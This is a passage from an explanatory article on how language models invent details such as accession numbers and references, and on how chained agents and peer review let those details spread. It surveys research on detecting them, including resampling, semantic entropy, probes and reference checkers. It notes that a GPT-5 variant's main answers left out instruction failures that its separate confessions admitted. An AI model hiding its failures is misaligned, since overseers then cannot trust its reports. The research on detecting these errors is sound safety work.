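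The evaluator that scored quality judged internal consistency without access to the correct figures, and it gave the lowest score to the reports with the fewest errors. In 87 of 266 corrections, the false figure was removed but the next agent did not use the correct one, which left a gap in the text. A smooth report with a false number can score higher with such an evaluator than an accurate report with a number missing. But the score differed by 0.28 between the first two arrangements, even though the end check did not alter the reports, so some of the differences in score may be due to chance.

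The checks at the three hand-offs flagged 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the false figures. Singh and Pawar subtract these from 100% to get "escape" rates of 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%, and multiply the rates to predict how many errors survive:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 10.6%.

The third check's 89% escape rate is misleading. The percentages appear to be shares of all 346 errors, but only about a quarter of those errors were still in the text by the third check. If so, that check flagged roughly 43% of the errors it could have found, and its escape rate was closer to 57%.

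Multiplying the rates also assumes that the checks miss errors independently. Together, the three checks flagged 76.9% of the errors, only 1.5 points more than the first check alone. They all used the same method, so they usually missed the same errors. Repeated checks of the same kind, like repeated mentions of the same number, can provide much less evidence than independent ones would.

### Why some chains reduce errors

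Passing text from one model to another does not always make errors worse. *Hallucination Cascade* describes 500 chains of two or three models answering questions on ten subjects, including photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. The models were GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B. Each model in a chain could read the original question and all earlier answers.

The researchers scored each answer for unsupported claims on a scale from 0 to 1. In the three-model chains, the average score fell from 0.422 to 0.272. They also matched claims between one answer and the next, with these results:

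| What happened to the claim | Share |
|---|---|
| Corrected | 35.2% |
| False claim kept | 21.3% |
| Weakened | 19.4% |
| Deleted | 11.4% |
| Made worse | 7.3% |
| True claim wrongly changed or removed | 3.8% |
| Changed in meaning | 1.6% |

Some of the improvement came from removing material rather than correcting it, and factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. The order of the models could also explain part of the fall in the score, because GPT-5.3 usually came first and Llama last. When the researchers tried all six orders, the final scores ranged from 0.263 to 0.338. All were below the single model's 0.417, so order alone probably doesn't account for the result.

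The two studies gave the later models very different chances to correct a mistake. A model that reads a false statement about photosynthesis can recognise the error from its training, and in *Hallucination Cascade* the later models also had the original question. Singh and Pawar's agents had neither the filings nor the question, only another agent's text about one company's accounts. A later model that reads EXAMPLE-A is in much the same position because it has nothing to check the number against.

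Neither experiment measured whether an error is harder to notice when it is repeated unchanged. The false figures in Singh and Pawar's experiment often turned into new claims, and *Hallucination Cascade* tracked all kinds of claims, not just repeated details.

### What passes peer review

Invented references can get past experts and into published papers. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, who also led the test of 26 models on missing references, audited biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026 and reported the results in a letter in *The Lancet*. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that does not exist, up from one in 458 in 2025 and one in 2,828 in 2023.

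CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes an audit of 2.5 million papers by Topaz's team. They checked 97.1 million references and found that 4,046, in 2,810 papers, matched no existing publication. Their automated system had a precision of 91%, so about one in eleven of the references it flagged may have been genuine. The total is far below the 146,932 hallucinated citations that another audit estimated for 2025 alone. One likely reason is that Topaz's team started from references with an identifier, which would miss many invented ones.

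The false references were correctly formatted, suited the paper's topic, named real researchers and had plausible dates. In one 2025 paper on surgical techniques, 18 of the 30 references that the team checked were invented, and all 18 were tailored to the paper's narrow subject. A reviewer checking that list for errors of form or relevance would have found none.

Corrections are rare even after someone has identified the problem. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the flagged papers remained uncorrected. That figure reflects how publishers respond more than how hard the references are to spot.

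The audit does not compare repeated errors with single ones. It checked reference lists, where a paper normally lists each source once, however often the text cites it. Of the affected papers, 246 had at least three fabricated references, but those were different references, not one repeated. The audit also included only errors that had already passed review. To find out whether repetition helps an invention get through, researchers would need to know how many repeated and single inventions reviewers had caught in submitted manuscripts.

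None of the studies discussed here tests the stronger claim directly. To test it, researchers could give readers one of three versions of the same report, in which an invented number appears once, appears four times, or appears four times with one digit changed in one place. They could then measure how many readers questioned the number, with and without access to the repository.

### When repetition helps the reader

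Every mention of EXAMPLE-A is another chance for someone to look it up. If each of n mentions leads a reader to search the repository with probability c, independently of the others, the chance of at least one search is

1 − (1 − c)ⁿ.

If c is 5%, the chance of catching the invention is 5% when it appears once and about 19% when it appears four times. Looking up any one mention exposes them all, and the researcher can then find the rest by searching the document for the same string. With a slip, checking a correct mention doesn't reveal a wrong digit elsewhere.

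The assumption of independence is doubtful, because some people check habitually and others never do. Kim and colleagues recorded which participants opened Theta's links. Each participant had four answers with links, and participants opened at least one link for 25.8% of those answers. If all participants had been equally likely to check each answer, independently of whether they checked the rest, about 70% would have opened at least one link. Only 119 of 308 (39%) did, and 45 of them opened links for all four answers.

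A fourth mention of an invented detail makes people who never check no more likely to notice it. The study involved four different questions, and checks on repeated mentions of one detail are probably even less independent. A reader who doesn't check a number in the methods section has little new reason to check it when it reappears in the table.

Checking seemed to help. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but did not open them, though the people who chose to check may have been more careful anyway. Most people who checked still gave the wrong answer, even though Theta's links led to real and mostly accurate pages.

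A failed search for EXAMPLE-A would be easier to interpret than a page of text, but people do not always act on a failed search, as *Mata v. Avianca* showed. A reader might assume that the dataset is private or that the repository has not released it yet. A typing error is a less likely explanation when the number appears identically four times, because the same error is unlikely to recur unless someone has copied it.

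## Which checks find the invented detail, and what reduces it?

Software that compared the four mentions of EXAMPLE-A would report no error, because they are identical. If asked about the number in the same conversation, the model could defend it again or retract it, and a retraction would be weak evidence of whether the number was wrong. More useful checks remove the number from the model's context before asking again, or compare it with a source outside the model.

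### Asking again in a fresh context

The researcher can open a new session, repeat the original request and compare the two reports. If the model has no information about the digits, the new report will almost certainly give a different number.

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, automated this comparison. Their best version has three steps:

1. A model writes the passage that needs checking.
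2. The model responds to the same request 20 more times, at a temperature of 1 and without access to the first passage.
3. A model compares each sentence of the first passage with each new passage and answers whether the new passage supports it. "Yes" scores 0, "no" scores 1 and anything else scores 0.5.

A sentence's final score is its average over the 20 new passages. The sentence that introduces EXAMPLE-A would score 1 if every new passage gave a different number, and 0.5 if half of them repeated the original number. A true sentence can also score high, because a new passage that leaves its subject out does not support it.

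The researchers tested the method on 238 Wikipedia-style articles written by GPT-3. Human annotators judged 73% of the sentences in these articles at least partly false. The table shows how well each method ranked the sentences, measured by the area under the precision–recall curve, where 100 is a perfect score.

| Method | Finding false sentences | Finding true sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 73.0 | 27.0 |
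| GPT-3's average token probability | 83.2 | 54.0 |
| Comparison with 20 new passages | 93.4 | 67.1 |
| Comparison with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article | 93.6 | 73.1 |

Checking an article against one paragraph from a real source worked slightly better than checking it against 20 passages from the model. It also took much less computation, since the articles had about eight sentences each, and comparing each sentence with 20 passages takes 160 yes/no questions per article.

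Semantic entropy, the measure developed by OATML, needs only one question and several answers. The model answers the question ten times, and a second model sorts the answers into groups. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "EXAMPLE-A" and "The number is EXAMPLE-A" count as one answer. If nₖ of M answers fall into group k, the simplest version of the measure is

SE = −Σ (nₖ/M) log₂(nₖ/M).

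Suppose the researcher asks for the dataset's accession number in ten fresh sessions, without mentioning EXAMPLE-A.

| Ten answers | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten different numbers | 10 × 0.1 × 3.32 | 3.32 bits |
| One number six times, another three times, a third once | 0.44 + 0.52 + 0.33 | about 1.3 bits |
| The same number ten times | 1 × 0 | 0 bits |

EXAMPLE-A should produce the first result. A genuine number that the model has learned should produce the last, but so would an invented one that never varies. The model might also say it doesn't know. In its tests on longer texts, OATML assigned the maximum uncertainty if more than half of the answers were refusals. That rule suits this case because a model that declines to give the number in a fresh session probably had no basis for it in the report.

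Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUC of 0.79. Ordinary entropy, which treats different wordings as different answers, scored 0.69.

For longer texts, OATML breaks the passage into claims, writes six questions about each claim and collects three new answers to each question. The prompt for these answers includes the text written so far, which could hide a repeated invention. When the software checks the methods section, the earlier text does not yet contain EXAMPLE-A, so the answers should vary. By the data statement, the earlier text contains the number three times, so the model could copy it and the entropy could fall close to zero. This is an inference from the published prompts, since OATML tested the method on short biographies. Checking the first mention or leaving out the earlier text would avoid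 the problem.

*FactSelfCheck* (2025) extends these methods by checking individual facts, which helps when one sentence combines a real repository with an invented number. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that about 12% of Llama 3 8B's hallucinations on a set of factual questions were identical in all ten runs. Its remedy is to train the model to vary its answers more when it is uncertain, so that resampling can expose more errors.

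*BEACON* (2026) reports much worse results for the older methods. On its benchmark, semantic entropy scored an AUC of 0.595 and an approximation of SelfCheckGPT scored 0.579, both only a little better than chance. Combining 31 measures, including semantic entropy, raised the AUC to 0.825. That figure comes from the best run on the developers' own benchmark, so it may overstate the new method's performance. Even so, the gap between semantic entropy's scores of 0.79 and 0.595 shows how much its performance depends on the questions and models in the test.

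### Asking an indirect question

A direct question about a reference, such as "Does this paper exist?", has only two possible answers, so several sessions can easily agree by chance. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) also asked an indirect question, "Who wrote this paper?", in three separate sessions and had the model estimate how much the author lists overlapped. The idea came from police interviews, in which detectives question witnesses separately and ask open questions.

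Six models each generated 1,000 titles on computer-science topics, and the researchers searched the web for each exact title to decide which were real. GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles. The indirect question separated its real titles from its invented ones with an AUC of 0.878, about the same as the best direct question (0.887). The indirect question worked better than the direct ones for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, and combining both kinds of question worked best for every model.

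The combined check took more than 30 requests per title, and Agrawal and colleagues call their methods "only partially reliable and impractically expensive". They add that checking a publication index would be more accurate if detection were the only aim.

The indirect question fails when the title suggests an author. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*, then in all three sessions attributed it to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*. The check can also reject a real paper if the model has learned its title but not its authors.

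For EXAMPLE-A, a good indirect question is who deposited the dataset. The model would probably name different institutions in separate sessions, or decline to answer. Asking which platform hosts it is a weaker test, because the model might infer the same platform every time from the number's opening letters.

### Looking up the record

The most direct check is to search the repository that supposedly issued the number. For EXAMPLE-A, the search would find no record. But some invented numbers match real records. If a repository had issued 400,000 of a million possible six-digit numbers, a random number would belong to a real dataset 40% of the time.

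A fabricated reference can include a real DOI, the identifier that publishers assign to an article. In June 2025, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write six literature reviews on mental health (*Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, 2025). Of the 176 references, 35 were fabricated, and 33 of those came with a DOI. Twenty-one of the 33 DOIs (64%) led to real but unrelated articles, and the other 12 did not work. Checking only whether each DOI existed would therefore have missed those 21 fabricated references.

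Comparing each reference with the record would have exposed all 33 invented ones. But the DOI was also wrong in 51 of the 135 real references for which the researchers could check it, so 51 of the 84 wrong DOIs (61%) belonged to works that exist. A mismatch therefore proves that the reference contains an error, but the work may still exist.

To check whether each reference was real, Linardon and colleagues searched for it in Google Scholar, then by its authors and by its title. If they found nothing, they tried other databases and then checked the journal issue where the article should have appeared. They counted a work as real if its title and authors closely matched an actual publication.

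GPT-4o invented references more often on less familiar subjects. It made up 6% of its references on major depression, 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder. The study used one model and one review per prompt, so these percentages may not apply to other models.

For a dataset, the researcher should compare the record's title, depositor, period, location and number of entries with the report's description. If the report describes hospital admissions, a valid record number that leads to a study of plant genes would be easy to spot as an error, but one that leads to hospital admissions in the wrong country would take more careful reading to catch.

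### Automated reference checks

Several tools automate this comparison for references. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to split a reference into title, authors, venue and year, then finds the closest papers in Semantic Scholar, a free academic search service, and scores how well each field matches. *CiteAudit* describes a similar comparison that also covers identifiers. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) proposes checking the link first, then the title and authors, then the remaining details across several indexes. It recommends that a person review any reference that fails, because indexes have gaps and unusual formatting can cause false alarms.

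That caution is justified. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found problems in 33, including wrong DOIs, mismatched authors and works they could not verify. The last column is calculated from their counts.

| Tool | Problem references found, out of 33 | Sound references wrongly flagged, out of 71 | Share of flagged references that had a problem |
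|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |

The best of these shares is only about half, even though almost a third of the references in the test had problems. In most published papers, far fewer references do. Picazo-Sanchez and Ortiz-Martin (2026), in *Evaluating the Integrity of LLM-Generated Citations*, confirmed eight fabricated references among 127,063 in papers published in 2023. If Hallucinator wrongly flagged sound references in those papers at the same rate as in the test, it would raise about 50,000 false alarms. Invented references have become more common since 2023, but someone would still have to check many real ones.

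Many of the false alarms come from errors in extracting references from PDFs and from gaps in the databases. A researcher can avoid most of these problems by pasting the exact accession number into the catalogue of the repository that should have issued it. If the search finds nothing, the record might still be private, and the repository's staff may be able to say whether they issued the number.

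### Hiding the draft from the checker

Some methods build a check into the writing process. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) describes one in which the model drafts a response, plans questions to test the draft, answers them, and writes a final version.

In the simplest form, the model writes the draft and the answers in one continuous text, so it can copy its answers from the draft. The "factored" form removes the draft from the context before the model answers. This reduced repetition and improved the results.

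Suppose the model plans the question "What is the accession number of the hospital admissions dataset?" With the draft in its context, it would very probably answer EXAMPLE-A. Without the draft, it would give another number or decline, and the final step could detect the disagreement.

The wording of the questions matters, because "Which platform hosts EXAMPLE-A?" puts the identifier back into the context. The model might also treat its second answer as a correction and replace EXAMPLE-A with another invention. It would be safer to remove any identifier that differs between the draft and the answer until someone has looked it up. This check would still miss an invention that the model produces every time.

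The factored form also takes more computing. If the model answers each question separately, ten questions require 13 requests: one for the draft, one for the plan, ten for the answers and one for the final version.

### Removing the model's earlier replies

In a long conversation, software can leave out the model's earlier replies when it prompts the model for the next one. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, using real chatbot conversations and four models, including GPT-5.2. They compared the models' replies to the full conversation with their replies to several shorter versions, using GPT-5 as the judge.

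Replacing each of the model's earlier replies with a one-sentence summary often produced better replies than keeping the full text, and used about an eighth as much context. Replacing them with a placeholder while keeping the user's messages lowered quality modestly, and deleting the whole history lowered it substantially.

Huang and colleagues also used Claude Haiku 4.5 to look for replies by GPT-5.2 that relied too heavily on earlier ones. Haiku flagged 104 of 729 replies (14.3%), and in 27 of these GPT-5.2 had repeated a false fact or treated it as true. The researchers then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and regenerated those 27 replies. None of the new versions carried over a false fact.

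Part of this result follows from the design, because a model can't copy a false fact that is no longer in its context. The researchers also retested only flagged replies, and some of those might have changed on a second attempt even with the original history. Still, the test shows that conversation length alone did not cause these errors.

Leaving out all of the model's earlier replies would also remove useful information, so Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to decide, for each new message, whether the model needed them. With this filter, GPT-5.2 kept over 99% of the performance it had with the full history while using 87% as many tokens. The performance figure is based on GPT-5's overall ratings of the replies and doesn't measure how many false facts they contained.

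This method could miss EXAMPLE-A because a summary might include the number, and because the researcher's own question about it would stay in the context.

In a single report, hiding the earlier sections could expose EXAMPLE-A, because its mentions would probably no longer match. Genuine numbers would change too unless the software supplied them again, so for long reports this method is more useful for checking than for writing.

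### Flagging details as the model writes them

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates, citations and similar details while a model is still writing. For each token i, the basic probe calculates

pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b),

where hᵢ is the model's internal activity at that token, w and b are values learned in training, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. The score for a whole detail is the highest score of any of its tokens. This suits accession numbers, because the opening letters may be correct even if the digits are invented.

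To create training data, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 search the web and label the details in long answers as supported or unsupported. When they tested this process on real text into which they had inserted errors, it caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details.

On long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, the basic probe had an AUC of 0.87. A version that also adjusted the model slightly reached 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of supported details, the better probe found 72% of the unsupported ones. In a report with 100 details, ten of them invented, it would find about seven of the ten and wrongly flag nine others.

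The probe takes little extra computation because it uses activity that the model computes anyway. Obeso and colleagues used it to stop the model from answering whenever a token's score was too high, but meaningfully reducing false answers this way also meant losing about half of the correct ones. They consider the method too unreliable for general use.

Users of commercial chatbots usually can't read a model's internal activity, but they could run its text through an open model with a probe. Among the five open models in the study, the AUC typically fell by only 0.02 to 0.04 when a probe checked another model's text. Probes on smaller models did worse on text from larger ones, perhaps because the larger models stated facts that the smaller ones had not learned.

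Obeso and colleagues also warn that the method can miss false connections between real things. For example, it could miss the error if the report attached a genuine accession number to the wrong hospital study. The probe might also give later mentions of EXAMPLE-A lower scores than the first, because the model is copying the number by then. Obeso and colleagues did not compare first and later mentions.

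*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the basic probe with small neural networks, which can pick up more complex patterns. It reports better detection with less training time.

### Copying the number from a record

Software could prevent the model from writing accession numbers. The model would search the repository and choose a record, and the software would copy the number from that record into the report. If the search found no suitable record, the software would leave the space blank. A simpler version would let the model write the number but block it unless it appears in a retrieved record.

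Either design would stop EXAMPLE-A, as long as the records come from the issuing repository. A general web search might instead find a page that repeats the invented detail. The software would also need a connection to every repository that its users cite, and it would leave out some real datasets that its search missed.

This method guarantees that the number came from a record, but the record may not fit the report. False descriptions of real sources could remain, as they did with web search in the HalluHard tests, so someone still has to compare the record with the claim.

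### Asking for a separate confession

In 2025, OpenAI researchers trained a version of GPT-5 to write a confession after its main answer, reporting any instructions it had failed to follow. The training rewarded the confession only for honesty, and an admission did not reduce the reward for the main answer. The model often confessed to failings its main answer had not mentioned, but the training improved its honesty only modestly.

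A confession could expose EXAMPLE-A if the model has some internal signal that the number is a guess. Without that signal, the model could honestly report no problem. The confession also comes after the answer, so it doesn't prevent the invention and helps only if someone reads it and acts on it.

Penalising wrong guesses during training more directly discourages the model from inventing the number. This could work together with the other approach, which affects whether the model admits to having guessed.

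### Correcting the whole report

Suppose the researcher finds no record of EXAMPLE-A in the repository. A text search will find the other identical mentions, but the researcher should also check for versions with different spacing and for the number inside web links and images.

The facts that depend on the number are harder to find because most don't contain it. Huang and colleagues describe a conversation in which a user asked for code that grouped data with a method called UMAP, then asked for t-SNE instead. The model switched methods but kept a setting from the UMAP code, which introduced a bug. A search for "UMAP" might not have found that setting.

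The researcher therefore needs to check whether each claim would still have support without EXAMPLE-A. The table shows this check applied to the details the model added earlier.

| Claim in the report | How it depends on EXAMPLE-A | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The accession number, in four places | It is the invented detail | Delete it, or replace it with a number from a verified record |
| 50,000 admissions, the hosting platform and the deposit date | They describe the invented dataset | Delete them, or take new values from the real record |
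| 2,000 admissions for heatstroke | It is 4% of the invented 50,000 | Recalculate it from real data, or delete it |
| Findings about heatwaves and admissions | They supposedly come from the dataset | Find the data and the analysis behind them, or withdraw them |

The last row matters most. If the researcher analysed a real dataset and the model gave it a false accession number, the findings may stand once the description is corrected. If nobody can find any data, the findings are probably invented too, and a new accession number would only make them look better supported.

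The researcher should make these changes in the document and then start a new session with the corrected version, because telling the model about the error in the old conversation leaves every earlier mention in the context. In the conversations Huang and colleagues examined, the most common problem was that the model followed an earlier reply despite the user's new instructions. Any saved notes, summaries or outlines that contain EXAMPLE-A also need correcting, or it could reappear in a later session.

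Anyone who has received the report also needs the correction, including the colleague whose own report cites EXAMPLE-A. The colleague's report needs the same claim-by-claim check, because their model may have added a different sample size, platform or deposit date.
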